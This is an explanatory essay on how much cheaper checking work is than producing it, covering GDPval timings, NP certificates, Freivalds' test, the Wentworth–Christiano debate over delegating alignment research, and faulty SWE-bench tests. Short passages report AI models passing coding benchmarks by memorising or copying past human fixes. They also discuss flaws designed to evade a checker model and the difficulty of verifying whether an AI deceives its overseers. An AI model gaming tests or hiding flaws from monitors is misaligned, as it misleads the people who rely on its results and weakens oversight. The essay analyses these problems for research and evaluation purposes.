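# How much cheaper checking is than producing: software, proofs and experimental research

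## What does it mean to say that checking is cheaper than producing?

Checking a piece of work can take much less effort than producing it. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives a standard example. A computer can confirm in a split second that two 1,000-digit prime numbers multiply to a given product, but recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* uses the name "asymmetry of verification" for the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. This matters because AI systems now produce software, proofs and research drafts quickly but with mistakes, which somebody has to find before anyone relies on the result. An unreliable system is tolerable when its work is easy to check, but it may save no effort if checking the work is as hard as doing it.

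A programmer might need an hour to write a function that sorts a list of customer names, while a test suite (a set of inputs paired with the outputs the function must give) runs in about a second. The tests show whether the function works on those inputs, but not whether it works on a list that nobody thought to include.

A theorem with a machine-checked proof is a more favourable case. A mathematician may have worked on the proof for years. Somebody must then rewrite it in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a formal proof. After that, the check may take minutes and leaves very little doubt about the reasoning.

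Reading a paper that claims a drug shrinks tumours takes an afternoon, and rerunning its analysis takes perhaps a few days. But testing whether the drug does shrink tumours means treating new animals or patients, which can cost as much as the first experiment.

Three quantities let us compare such cases. *Generation cost*, g, is the money or time needed to produce one result. *Verification cost*, v, is the money or time needed to check that result to a stated standard. The *cost ratio* is r = v/g, so checking is cheaper than producing when r is below 1. The ratio is tiny for the sorting function. For the drug, it is near 0 if the check is a careful reading and near 1 if the check is a second experiment.

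### The standard of the check

As the drug shows, r has no meaning until someone sets the standard. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint on measuring the time AI saves, uses the example of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings, which Lijo assumes would take an analyst ninety minutes by hand. In a small experiment on such briefs, Lijo planted one wrong figure in each AI draft, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. An AI reviewer then had a fixed number of lookups, each showing one line of one company's accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of the wrong figures with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line.

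Lijo assumed that a lookup takes three minutes. Compared with ninety minutes of work by hand, that makes r 0.033 for a check that finds a third of the errors, 0.10 for one that finds about half, and 0.30 for one that finds every error. The exact values deserve little weight, because the lookup time is an assumption and there were only 25 faulty drafts at each setting. Still, r has at least three values for the same brief, and the highest is nine times the lowest.

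The *catch rate*, s, is the share of wrong results that a check rejects. A *false acceptance* is a wrong result that passes the check, such as a brief that goes to the client after review with last year's revenue still in it. A *false rejection* is a correct result that the check rejects, as when a reviewer misreads a filing and sends back a correct profit margin. Work is then redone unnecessarily, but no error gets through.

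Other writers use different terms. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of notes on checking the output of theorem-proving programs, calls a verifier "complete" if it finds every fault (s = 1) and "sound" if it makes no false rejections, and treats completeness as more important. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the discovery of knowledge through AI, uses the shares of valid and invalid candidates that a verifier accepts. The second share is 1 − s.

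Calling a result wrong requires a *specification*, a statement of what the result must do or show. The specification for Lijo's brief is that it must give revenue, net income and operating margin for each of three companies for the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026, and that each figure must match the filing.

Suppose the brief is only the start of a longer job. One AI worker extracts the figures, another builds a forecast on them, and a third writes an investment memo from the forecast. A task like this, done in sequence by several AI workers who each build on the previous one's result, is a *chain*. A wrong revenue figure in the brief will spoil the forecast and the memo, however well the later workers do their part. A *checkpoint* is a point in the chain where someone checks the work so far, and has it redone if it fails, before the next worker starts. Checkpoints add to the cost of a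 run, so how often to place them is an economic choice. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write software, runs with every step verified cost between 2.1 and 3.9 times as much as unchecked runs.

### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Verification includes both building a check and using it, which a single figure for v can obscure. If the check costs b to build and u per use, and is used n times, the verification cost per result is b/n + u.

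Suppose a programmer spends three hours writing tests for a function that takes one hour to write, and running the tests takes almost no time. If nobody ever changes the function, r, the ratio of checking time to production time, is 3. If the team rewrites the function thirty times, taking an hour each time, the tests take six minutes per version and r is 0.1. A quoted ratio for software can fall almost anywhere between those values, depending on whether the person quoting it counted the time spent writing the tests.

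Verifiers can also end up doing work that the producer could have done once. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, observes that a scientific paper's author structures the argument once, while every reviewer or reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the claims, evidence and unstated assumptions from the prose. Most of the effort here is in u, and each verifier repeats it. Ma proposes that authors record the structure of the argument alongside the paper, which raises g a little and lowers v for every later verifier. Certificates, which are extra material delivered with a result to make it quick to check, also add work for the producer to reduce work for verifiers.

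### Whether the specification was right

A result can meet its specification and still be useless. A brief may match the filings line for line but lack the full-year figures the client needed. A drug may shrink tumours in a trial that meets every stated requirement, yet not help any patient live longer. In a blog post on software verification, Keles argues that a machine can check only the facts that someone chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

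Checking the specification is therefore a separate job from checking work against it, with its own cost and catch rate, and published cost ratios seldom include it. It is also harder to automate, because the specification has to be compared with what somebody wanted, which may not be written down. A very low r for a test suite or a proof assistant is best read as covering only the check against the specification.

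### Measured times for office work

The most useful measurements for professional work in general come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and accountants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a memo or a design. Other experts in the same occupation compared AI deliverables with human ones without being told which was which.

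On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do the task, and an expert grader took 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable. Relative to human production, r is therefore 109/404, or about 0.27. In money, the averages are $361 and $86, which gives 0.24. Checking takes about a quarter of the time and money that producing does, a modest advantage compared with the sorting function.

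The ratio is much higher when a model produces the work. Patwardhan and colleagues give a "naive" speed-up of 90x for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. This is the human's time divided by the model's, so a deliverable that takes a human 404 minutes takes the model about 4.5 minutes. Reviewing it takes 109 minutes, which gives an r of about 24. The naive cost ratio is 474x, so a deliverable costs about 76 cents to generate and r is about 113 in money.

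The naive figure leaves out review, and it leaves out what happens when the deliverable is no good. To include both, Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task personally if the output falls short. In the notation used above, with H for the expert's own time and w for the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's deliverable to the human one, the expected time is

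T = g + v + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5, w was 39%. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the speedup falls from 90x to 404/360, or 1.12x. If the expert keeps going back to the model until a deliverable passes, the speedup is 1.39x. The table below shows the same calculation for OpenAI's older models. Its third and fourth columns were calculated by division from the published ratios.

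| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Minutes to generate | r against the model | Naive speed-up | Speed-up after one try, review and redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 88 | 327x | 0.87x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 50 | 186x | 1.02x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 43 | 161x | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 24 | 90x | 1.12x |

Only the fastest model makes the expert slower overall. Trying a model first saves time only when g + v is less than w × H. Because g is so small, this nearly amounts to w being larger than v/H, which is the 0.27 computed above. The ratio of checking time to human production time is therefore roughly the success rate a model must reach before it is worth trying. GPT-4o fell well short of that rate, and o4-mini barely exceeded it.

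Review time also limits how much time any model can save. As Lijo points out, if all of GPT-5's drafts were acceptable, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reading each one, and the speed-up would be 3.56x. If generation were also instant, the speed-up would be about 3.7x. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, illustrates the same limit for a process that runs strictly in sequence. If generation takes 20% of the total time, a generator that is twenty times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast.

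The speed-up in a real workflow, between 1.12x and 3.56x, depends largely on the standard the work has to meet. The formula counts a deliverable as a failure unless graders preferred it to the expert's. When OpenAI had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that 29%, the speed-up would be roughly 2.2x (counting ties as losses).

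The formula also assumes the reviewer is infallible. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) has a more general version, in which the worker redoes a faulty result only if the check detects the fault. The last term then becomes (1 − w) × s × H, where s is the catch rate. If the catch rate is 80% and everything else stays the same, the GPT-5 speed-up rises from 1.12x to 1.30x, because nobody spends time redoing the faulty work that the check misses. About 12% of all deliverables now go out faulty, so the speed-up is hard to interpret without the catch rate.

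### How far to trust the 109 minutes

The review time comes from grading, which differs somewhat from checking a colleague's draft. OpenAI's software timed each expert the first time they graded a given question, and graders ranked two or more deliverables against each other. The 109 minutes therefore include learning the task and reading a competing deliverable, and someone who had commissioned the work would probably need less time. But a grader can decide which of two spreadsheets is better without tracing every number, and an audit that traced them all might well take longer. Two human graders of the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time, so the verdict was far from certain even after 109 minutes.

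The 404-minute figure comes from the experts' own reports of how long their tasks took, which other reviewers in the occupation validated. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they count no time for reviewing the human's work, although offices commonly review that too, and that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The formula also leaves out the work of figuring out what the task is. Graders judged 89% of the requests well specified, which is probably a higher share than in most offices, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to less than half their length.

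The models in the table are also old. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran newer open-weight models on the same 220 tasks. The model that produced the most value, GLM 5.2, took 22.7 minutes and cost $1.92 per task. If review still takes 109 minutes, r for this model is about 5 in time and 45 in money, well below the GPT-5 values. The comparison is rough because Zeinali and colleagues weight their averages by each sector's share of GDP. Newer systems work through many steps before delivering a result. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 on its own adaptation of GDPval.

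Zeinali and colleagues also recorded times for experts who worked with AI, including prompting, waiting, review and correction. These experts spent about 23% less time than experts working alone, a speed-up of about 1.3x. Different people did the assisted and unassisted work, so this was not a controlled trial, but the speed-up is within the range that the formula gave for GPT-5 and far below 90x.

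### Why the ratio rises when production gets cheaper

The ratio r rose from 0.27 to 24 only because the producer changed; the same graders spent the same 109 minutes checking. A high r means that most of the remaining time goes to checking. It doesn't mean that checking has become harder or that using the model is a mistake, since 4.5 minutes of generation plus 109 of review is still far less than 404. A budget of B minutes yields B/(g + v) checked results, so with GPT-5's figures, instant generation would yield only 4% more. *NOVA* calls this the verification-dominated regime, in which the capacity to verify limits the rate of discovery.

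Falling prices also raise r. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its leading model's output by 20%. By OpenAI's account, the new version also produced 22% less text than its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval, and scored higher. Together these changes lower the bill for output by about 38%. If experts take as long as before to review the work, r measured against that bill rises by 60%. Longer runs lower it, as GLM 5.2 shows, so r against AI production need not rise every year.

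*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives two reasons why v does not fall along with g: feedback on whether a result was right can be slow, and few people have the expertise to judge it. Even a result that comes with a certificate can need a lot of human attention. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a counterexample in machine-learning theory that researchers found with help from language models. The result was correct and certified, but the human review was "extremely tedious", and the work had mostly moved from generating arguments to verifying them.

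*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that review becomes the bottleneck in software companies when output grows and the number of reviewers stays fixed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives figures for such a case. Machines can check 20% of the output and the available people can check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the volume doubles and the number of people stays the same, the share falls to 40%.

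## When is checking easier in principle, and when is it harder?

The gap in effort between checking and producing depends partly on who does the work and how fast they are, and partly on the problem itself. Computer scientists have studied the second part for half a century.

### Certificates and the class NP

You check a filled-in sudoku by confirming that every row, column and box contains all the digits from 1 to 9. That is 27 groups of nine cells, or 243 looks, plus a comparison with the printed digits. Filling in the grid can take much longer. A puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 blank cells, which gives 9⁵¹ possible fillings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A good method rules out nearly all of these without trying them, and a computer solves a newspaper puzzle almost instantly. But sudokus also come in larger sizes, such as 16 × 16 and 25 × 25. As the grid grows, the time to check it grows only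 in proportion to the number of cells, while the worst-case time to solve it grows explosively with every known method.

The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Can this sudoku be completed?", for which every yes answer has a certificate that lets a computer confirm it in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size n, such as n² or n³. For a sudoku, the certificate is the filled-in grid. The class P consists of the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

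Differential equations have the same feature, as Cook points out. Courses teach methods for solving them with little justification, but you can always check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. For example, you can check that y = e^(x²) solves y′ = 2xy by differentiating once, no matter how you found it.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not tell us

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly have no quick method that solves every case. Large sudokus would be among them because they are "NP-complete", meaning that a quick method for solving them would yield one for every problem in NP.

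The P ≠ NP conjecture concerns the worst cases, and many of the cases that people meet in practice are easy to solve. A polynomial-time check can also be too slow for most purposes, for example if it takes n¹⁰ steps. Cook's example of the two 1,000-digit primes doesn't follow from P ≠ NP, because factoring could turn out to have a quick method even if other problems in NP are hard.

A filled-in grid is a short proof that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a comparably short kind of proof that works for every sudoku that has no solution.

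John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. P ≠ NP therefore supports only the conclusion that verification is easier than generation *among problems where verification is easy*, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim". That conclusion gives no reason to expect a business plan or a medical study to be much easier to check than to produce.

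### Freivalds' test: a cheap check with a known catch rate

Checking can be much cheaper than producing even when producing is not especially hard. Multiplying two n × n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the product needs n of them. Suppose that someone claims that the product of A and B is C. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test such a claim without repeating the work:

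1. Toss a coin n times to make a column x of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Bx).
3. Multiply C by x.
4. Reject C if the two columns differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so a trial takes about 3n².

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed C has 51 in place of 50. If the coins give x = (0, 1), then A(Bx) is (22, 50) and Cx is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. If they give x = (1, 0), then A(Bx) and Cx are both (19, 43), so the wrong product passes. Two of the four possible values of x catch this error.

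A wrong product passes each trial of the test with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. Suppose every coin except the j-th has landed. Row i of Dx equals some fixed number if the last coin gives 0, and that number plus the non-zero entry if it gives 1. At most one of these can be zero, and a wrong product passes only if every row of Dx is zero, so at most one result of the last coin lets it pass. If we run k trials with independent coin flips, the probability that they all miss a wrong product is at most 1/2ᵏ. A correct product always passes, provided the arithmetic is exact.

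With k trials on n × n matrices, the ratio of checking work to multiplication work is r = 3k/n, and the catch rate s is at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, twenty trials give an r of 0.06 and miss fewer than one wrong product in a million. For 10 × 10 matrices, twenty trials give an r of 6, so redoing the multiplication would be better. Large matrices can also be multiplied faster than by the schoolbook method, which narrows the gap somewhat.

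The guarantee holds for every wrong C, even one designed to pass, as long as the producer doesn't learn the coin tosses in advance. Someone who knew that x would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C, and the check would not detect the errors.

### Cases that run the other way

If a question is fixed and has one right answer, the checker can always solve it and compare answers, so r need never be much above 1. But r can be far higher when the producer chooses what to make and the checker has to judge the result.

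How hard a result is to check can depend on what the producer hands over with it. In Cook's example, multiplying two 1,000-digit primes takes a moment, and the result is certain to be a product of exactly two primes. But a stranger who receives only the 2,000-digit result has no known practical way to confirm this, because the available methods amount to factoring the number. If the producer also sends the two primes, the check is quick.

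Wentworth's own example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Even for some short programs, nobody knows the answer. One such program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that conjecture since 1742.

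Security is a practical example of this. A careful programmer can write a secure program by leaving out every feature that looks risky, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever features the author included. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post gives the example of websites that don't let users submit raw HTML, the language of web pages. Writing harmless HTML is easy, but confirming that a given piece is harmless is hard, so these sites make checking easier by restricting users to a simpler notation such as Markdown.

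Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that anyone with a verifier can turn it into a generator, given unlimited time, by trying candidates until one passes. The reverse doesn't work, because a generator needs to produce only some of the right answers. For example, a generator of halting programs can always return one that prints "hello", but that doesn't help determine whether any other program halts.

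### Checks that cover every input

The difficult checks above all involve claims about every possible case. One failing input is enough to refute the claim that no input breaks a program, but establishing it requires either trying every input or finding an argument that covers the untried ones. A claim that something exists, such as "this sudoku has a solution", can be established with a single example.

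Testing every possible input is seldom feasible. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, running them all would take nearly 600 years. Testing a random sample works reasonably well for an honest mistake that affects, say, one input in a thousand, since a few thousand tests will probably hit it. Sampling fails against someone who hides a flaw on purpose. If a programmer makes the function misbehave on one secret number, a million random tests have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of finding the flaw.

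When a matrix product is checked by multiplying by a random column of 0s and 1s, at least half of the possible columns will expose even a single wrong entry among a million. Ordinary software has no such guarantee, because a fault can sit in one place without affecting anything else. An attacker can concentrate on that one place, while the reviewer has to check the whole program.

### Wentworth's case against easy checking

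In comments on Wentworth's 2022 post, defenders of the view that verification is easy argued from experience that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A commenter defending Wentworth replied that people mostly notice, and outsource, the problems where checking is easy. On this view, reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem, and hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The response was that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making an error carried a death sentence. This matters for measuring r because a stricter standard can increase the effort of producing work as well as the effort of checking it.

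Wentworth extended the argument in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which tries to trace his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a single difference of belief. In Wentworth's account, Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy, and therefore expects that people can delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong. If he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would expect to find flaws he would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects people who delegate research to AI to be in the same position as those buyers.

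Several commenters objected that this misstates Christiano's view. One, writing as someone who shares that view, distinguished "verification is easy" from "verification is easier than generation". In the terms used here, the first claim is that v is low and the second is that r is below 1. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator show that v is high for a thorough check, but not that r is high, since building a better refrigerator from scratch would take vastly more work than finding the flaws in this one. The distinction seems right, and it makes the household examples considerably weaker evidence about r.

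It doesn't remove the worry about AI, though. A reply defending the post argued that one property that is both essential for safety and hard to verify, such as whether an AI system is deceiving its overseers, is enough to block the whole approach, even if everything else is easy to check. But for most delegated work, a check that catches a good share of the faults is still worth having. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what share of faults a check must catch for a given job, and r is little help in determining that.

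One commenter in the thread, a programmer, finds it hard to judge a single step a colleague has taken partway through a piece of code, because the step belongs to a plan that only the colleague knows. Reviewing the finished piece is much faster than writing it, but it may take months of use to learn whether it was the right feature to build. Checking in the middle of a task could therefore take more effort per unit of work than checking at a natural stopping place.

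Waiting until the end to check can make faults hard to locate. Another commenter imagines a product that works only if all of 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one component can't tell whether that component was at fault, and finding out may be a large project in itself.

### What a checker can ask for

The simplest way to make checking easier, among those suggested in the replies to Wentworth, is to send unclear work back. One commenter compares the halting problem to a request for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives the Goldbach program can ask for a different one. A commenter on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes the same approach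 to security. The halting problem rules out a tool that sorts all programs into secure and insecure, but it allows one that can also return "uncertain", in which case the author should improve the program.

Sending back every program the checker can't follow reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose every program the producer delivers is correct, but the checker can follow only one in four. Each accepted program then requires four attempts and four checks on average, for a total of 4(g + v). That is worthwhile when generation takes almost no time or money, as with many AI systems, but much less attractive when each attempt takes a month. Sending work back also doesn't catch incorrect programs that look obviously correct.

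The producer can also supply a certificate. For the 2,000-digit number, this is the pair of primes. For a program, it might be a proof that some counter goes down on every pass through a loop and can't go below zero, so the loop must end. Deciding whether an arbitrary program computes a given function is impossible in general, but a proof assistant can routinely check a formal proof that it does. The checker can also reject a proof that is too hard to follow. Supplying a certificate raises g, and somebody has to write a precise specification of what the program should do. In the thread under Wentworth's 2024 post, a commenter says that writing a specification for a contractor's code would take at least as much work as writing the code. The same commenter sees no way to write one for choosing a refrigerator, since people don't understand their own long-term preferences well enough to judge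 whether a proof has made the right assumptions about them.

The third suggestion relies on flaws usually being easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explains the idea in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, people can't reliably find all the subtle bugs in it. But if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. In logical terms, a bug report is a certificate for the claim "some input breaks this program". If the report is hard to follow, its author can prove the bug is real by breaking the program.

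There is some informal evidence that people can recognise even flaws designed to deceive once someone points them out. A sceptic in the thread under Wentworth's 2022 post had argued that if there were flaws people could not recognise even when shown them, we would mostly fail to notice those too. Another commenter replied partly by citing the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write innocent-looking code that did something malicious. This commenter had looked at a few of the entries, and their impression was that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after it was pointed out.

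Another commenter pointed out that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain, which seems to me the more serious difficulty with relying on bug reports. You can keep fixing bugs and asking for more indefinitely without anyone being able to say that the program does exactly what you want.

When a model checks a program and finds no flaw, the program is less likely to be flawed, by an amount that depends on the model's catch rate. Suppose that 30% of programs contain a serious flaw, and that the model finds a real flaw in 90% of those. If it finds nothing in a given program, the chance that the program is flawed falls from 30% to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. With a catch rate of 50%, it falls only to about 18%. The catch rate has to apply to the kind of flaws actually present. A rate measured on ordinary mistakes may be far too high for flaws that someone designed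 to escape that particular model.

### Wei's conditions, and work done beforehand

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, took a more optimistic view of checking in July 2025, though his examples include both easy and hard cases. He counts sudoku and crosswords as easy to verify, along with questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers can take hundreds of websites to find but only a direct search to confirm. He adds that engineers needed years to build Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. That is true of the features a visitor can see, but not of the site's security, which has to hold for every input.

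For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, Wei says checking takes about as much effort as producing. A checker has to read all the digits, and adding them takes hardly more work than reading them. An essay full of factual claims may take longer to fact-check than to write. Checking is hardest, relative to producing, for a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

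Wei's main interest is in training AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes a few seconds at most
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions from better to worse, as well as pass or fail them

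Only the second condition is about v for a single result. The first is about the specification, and the fourth is largely about the catch rate and false rejections. A check that misses half the errors would fail the fourth condition no matter how low its r is.

Wei's leading example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of the problems it worked on, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1, meets all five conditions. As broader evidence, Wei says that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also says that it is hard for benchmarks to become popular if they fail the first four conditions. The solved benchmarks are therefore a sample selected for being easy to check, much like the problems in NP, and can't show how well AI does on tasks that are hard to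 check.

Wei observes that work done beforehand can make checking easier relative to producing. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition math problem is trivial. With good tests, a reviewer can check a program without reading it line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous players is enough to check many answers, but the checker still has to look up less famous names.

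Kim points out that without an answer key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it, because a bare number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Kim calls answer keys and ready-made tests "privileged information", meaning that the checker could not have created them from the problem and the proposed solution. A critique of the solution, or a record of how a program ran, is "auxiliary information", which the checker could have worked out with enough time. Auxiliary information can save an enormous amount of computation, but it adds nothing to what the problem and solution already determine about correctness. For example, the two prime factors of a 2,000-digit number are fully determined by the number, but having them can make an otherwise infeasible check quick.

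Like a test suite, an answer key takes work to write once and can then be reused for every later check. It is worth writing for a competition with a thousand entrants, but not for a single answer that will be checked only once. Original research is usually close to the second case, and no answer key exists for an unsolved problem.

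## What does it cost to check software?

Programmers check software mostly by running tests and reading each other's code. Running tests takes very little work, but somebody has to write them first, and a program can pass all of its tests and still be wrong. A person has to spend time reading each change, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes.

### Running the tests

A *unit test* runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. One task in *Research Update* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, was to write a function that returns part of a text. The function must count each emoji as one character, even though a computer may store it as several codes. One test calls the function to get the first three characters of "hello" and passes if it returns "hel". The full suite makes 26 comparisons, most of them of this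 kind.

A computer can make these comparisons almost instantly, whether the function took ten minutes or ten days to write. The person who wrote the tests already worked out the right answers, so the computer doesn't have to do that or follow the reasoning in the code. The same tests can also check any number of rewritten versions, so nearly all of the work is in writing the tests.

The check takes little effort because it is narrow. The emoji test suite includes Hindi, Chinese and several skin tones, but no Arabic and no text longer than a few words. It doesn't measure how fast the function runs, and no unit test can measure whether the next programmer will understand the code. Nothing in ordinary software practice short of a formal proof covers every input.

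### Writing the tests, and checking them

METR didn't time the writing of these tests, but their length gives some idea of the work. Excluding blank lines, the human-written function is about 40 lines long and its tests are about 90. Test code is repetitive, so the tests may not have taken twice as long to write. The harder part of writing them is deciding what should happen in awkward cases, such as when someone asks for characters beyond the end of the text.

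Tests can also be wrong, and finding out takes skilled labour, as with SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023. Each of its problems comes from a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python (a programming language) projects. The project had already resolved it through a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before the project merges it into the shared code. An AI model gets the report or request and the old code, and must write its own change, or *patch*. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human fix and doesn't break the tests that passed before.

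The benchmark's creators didn't have to write these tests, because the projects' programmers already had, but establishing that the tests were fair took a lot of work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and that OpenAI kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. That is about 5,100 expert reviews, or about ten for every problem kept, before anybody used the tests to check a new patch.

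### Tests that reject correct code

Even after all this work, many of the tests were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these 138 problems were extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for someone who wrote working code, because of faults in the tests or the description.

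In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem, so a working solution that uses any other name fails before the tests compare any results. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that wasn't in the problem description. In one of these, a human fix had corrected three separate faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three although the description included only one. A further 5.1% had other defects.

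The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing. It found 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the full 500 even if the other 362 were all sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole set.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). An informal audit of the entire set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is a narrower category than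 broken, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The AI-assisted review found this problem in only 4.1%. Missing tests may be harder to notice than unreasonable ones, which produce a failure that someone can investigate.

Models also passed tasks that they should have had trouble with. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, so if 27.4% of the tasks were broken, at least 7.7% of all tasks were both broken and passed. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 14.4%. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Models may have passed others from memory, at least on the older benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that leading models could reproduce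 some of the original human fixes. Models may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

These audits probably overstate how often tests reject correct code in ordinary work. SWE-bench reused tests that programmers had written to confirm particular fixes, and the models never saw those tests. At a company, a programmer whose correct code fails a test can read the test and have it changed. But an AI system that can read the tests can also more easily write code that passes them without solving the problem.

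### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

In its 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged without changes.

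Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests missed. METR estimated that repairing a test-passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. METR calls this estimate rough, and it comes from only four cases. If it is roughly right, repairing a rejected change takes much less time than starting over.

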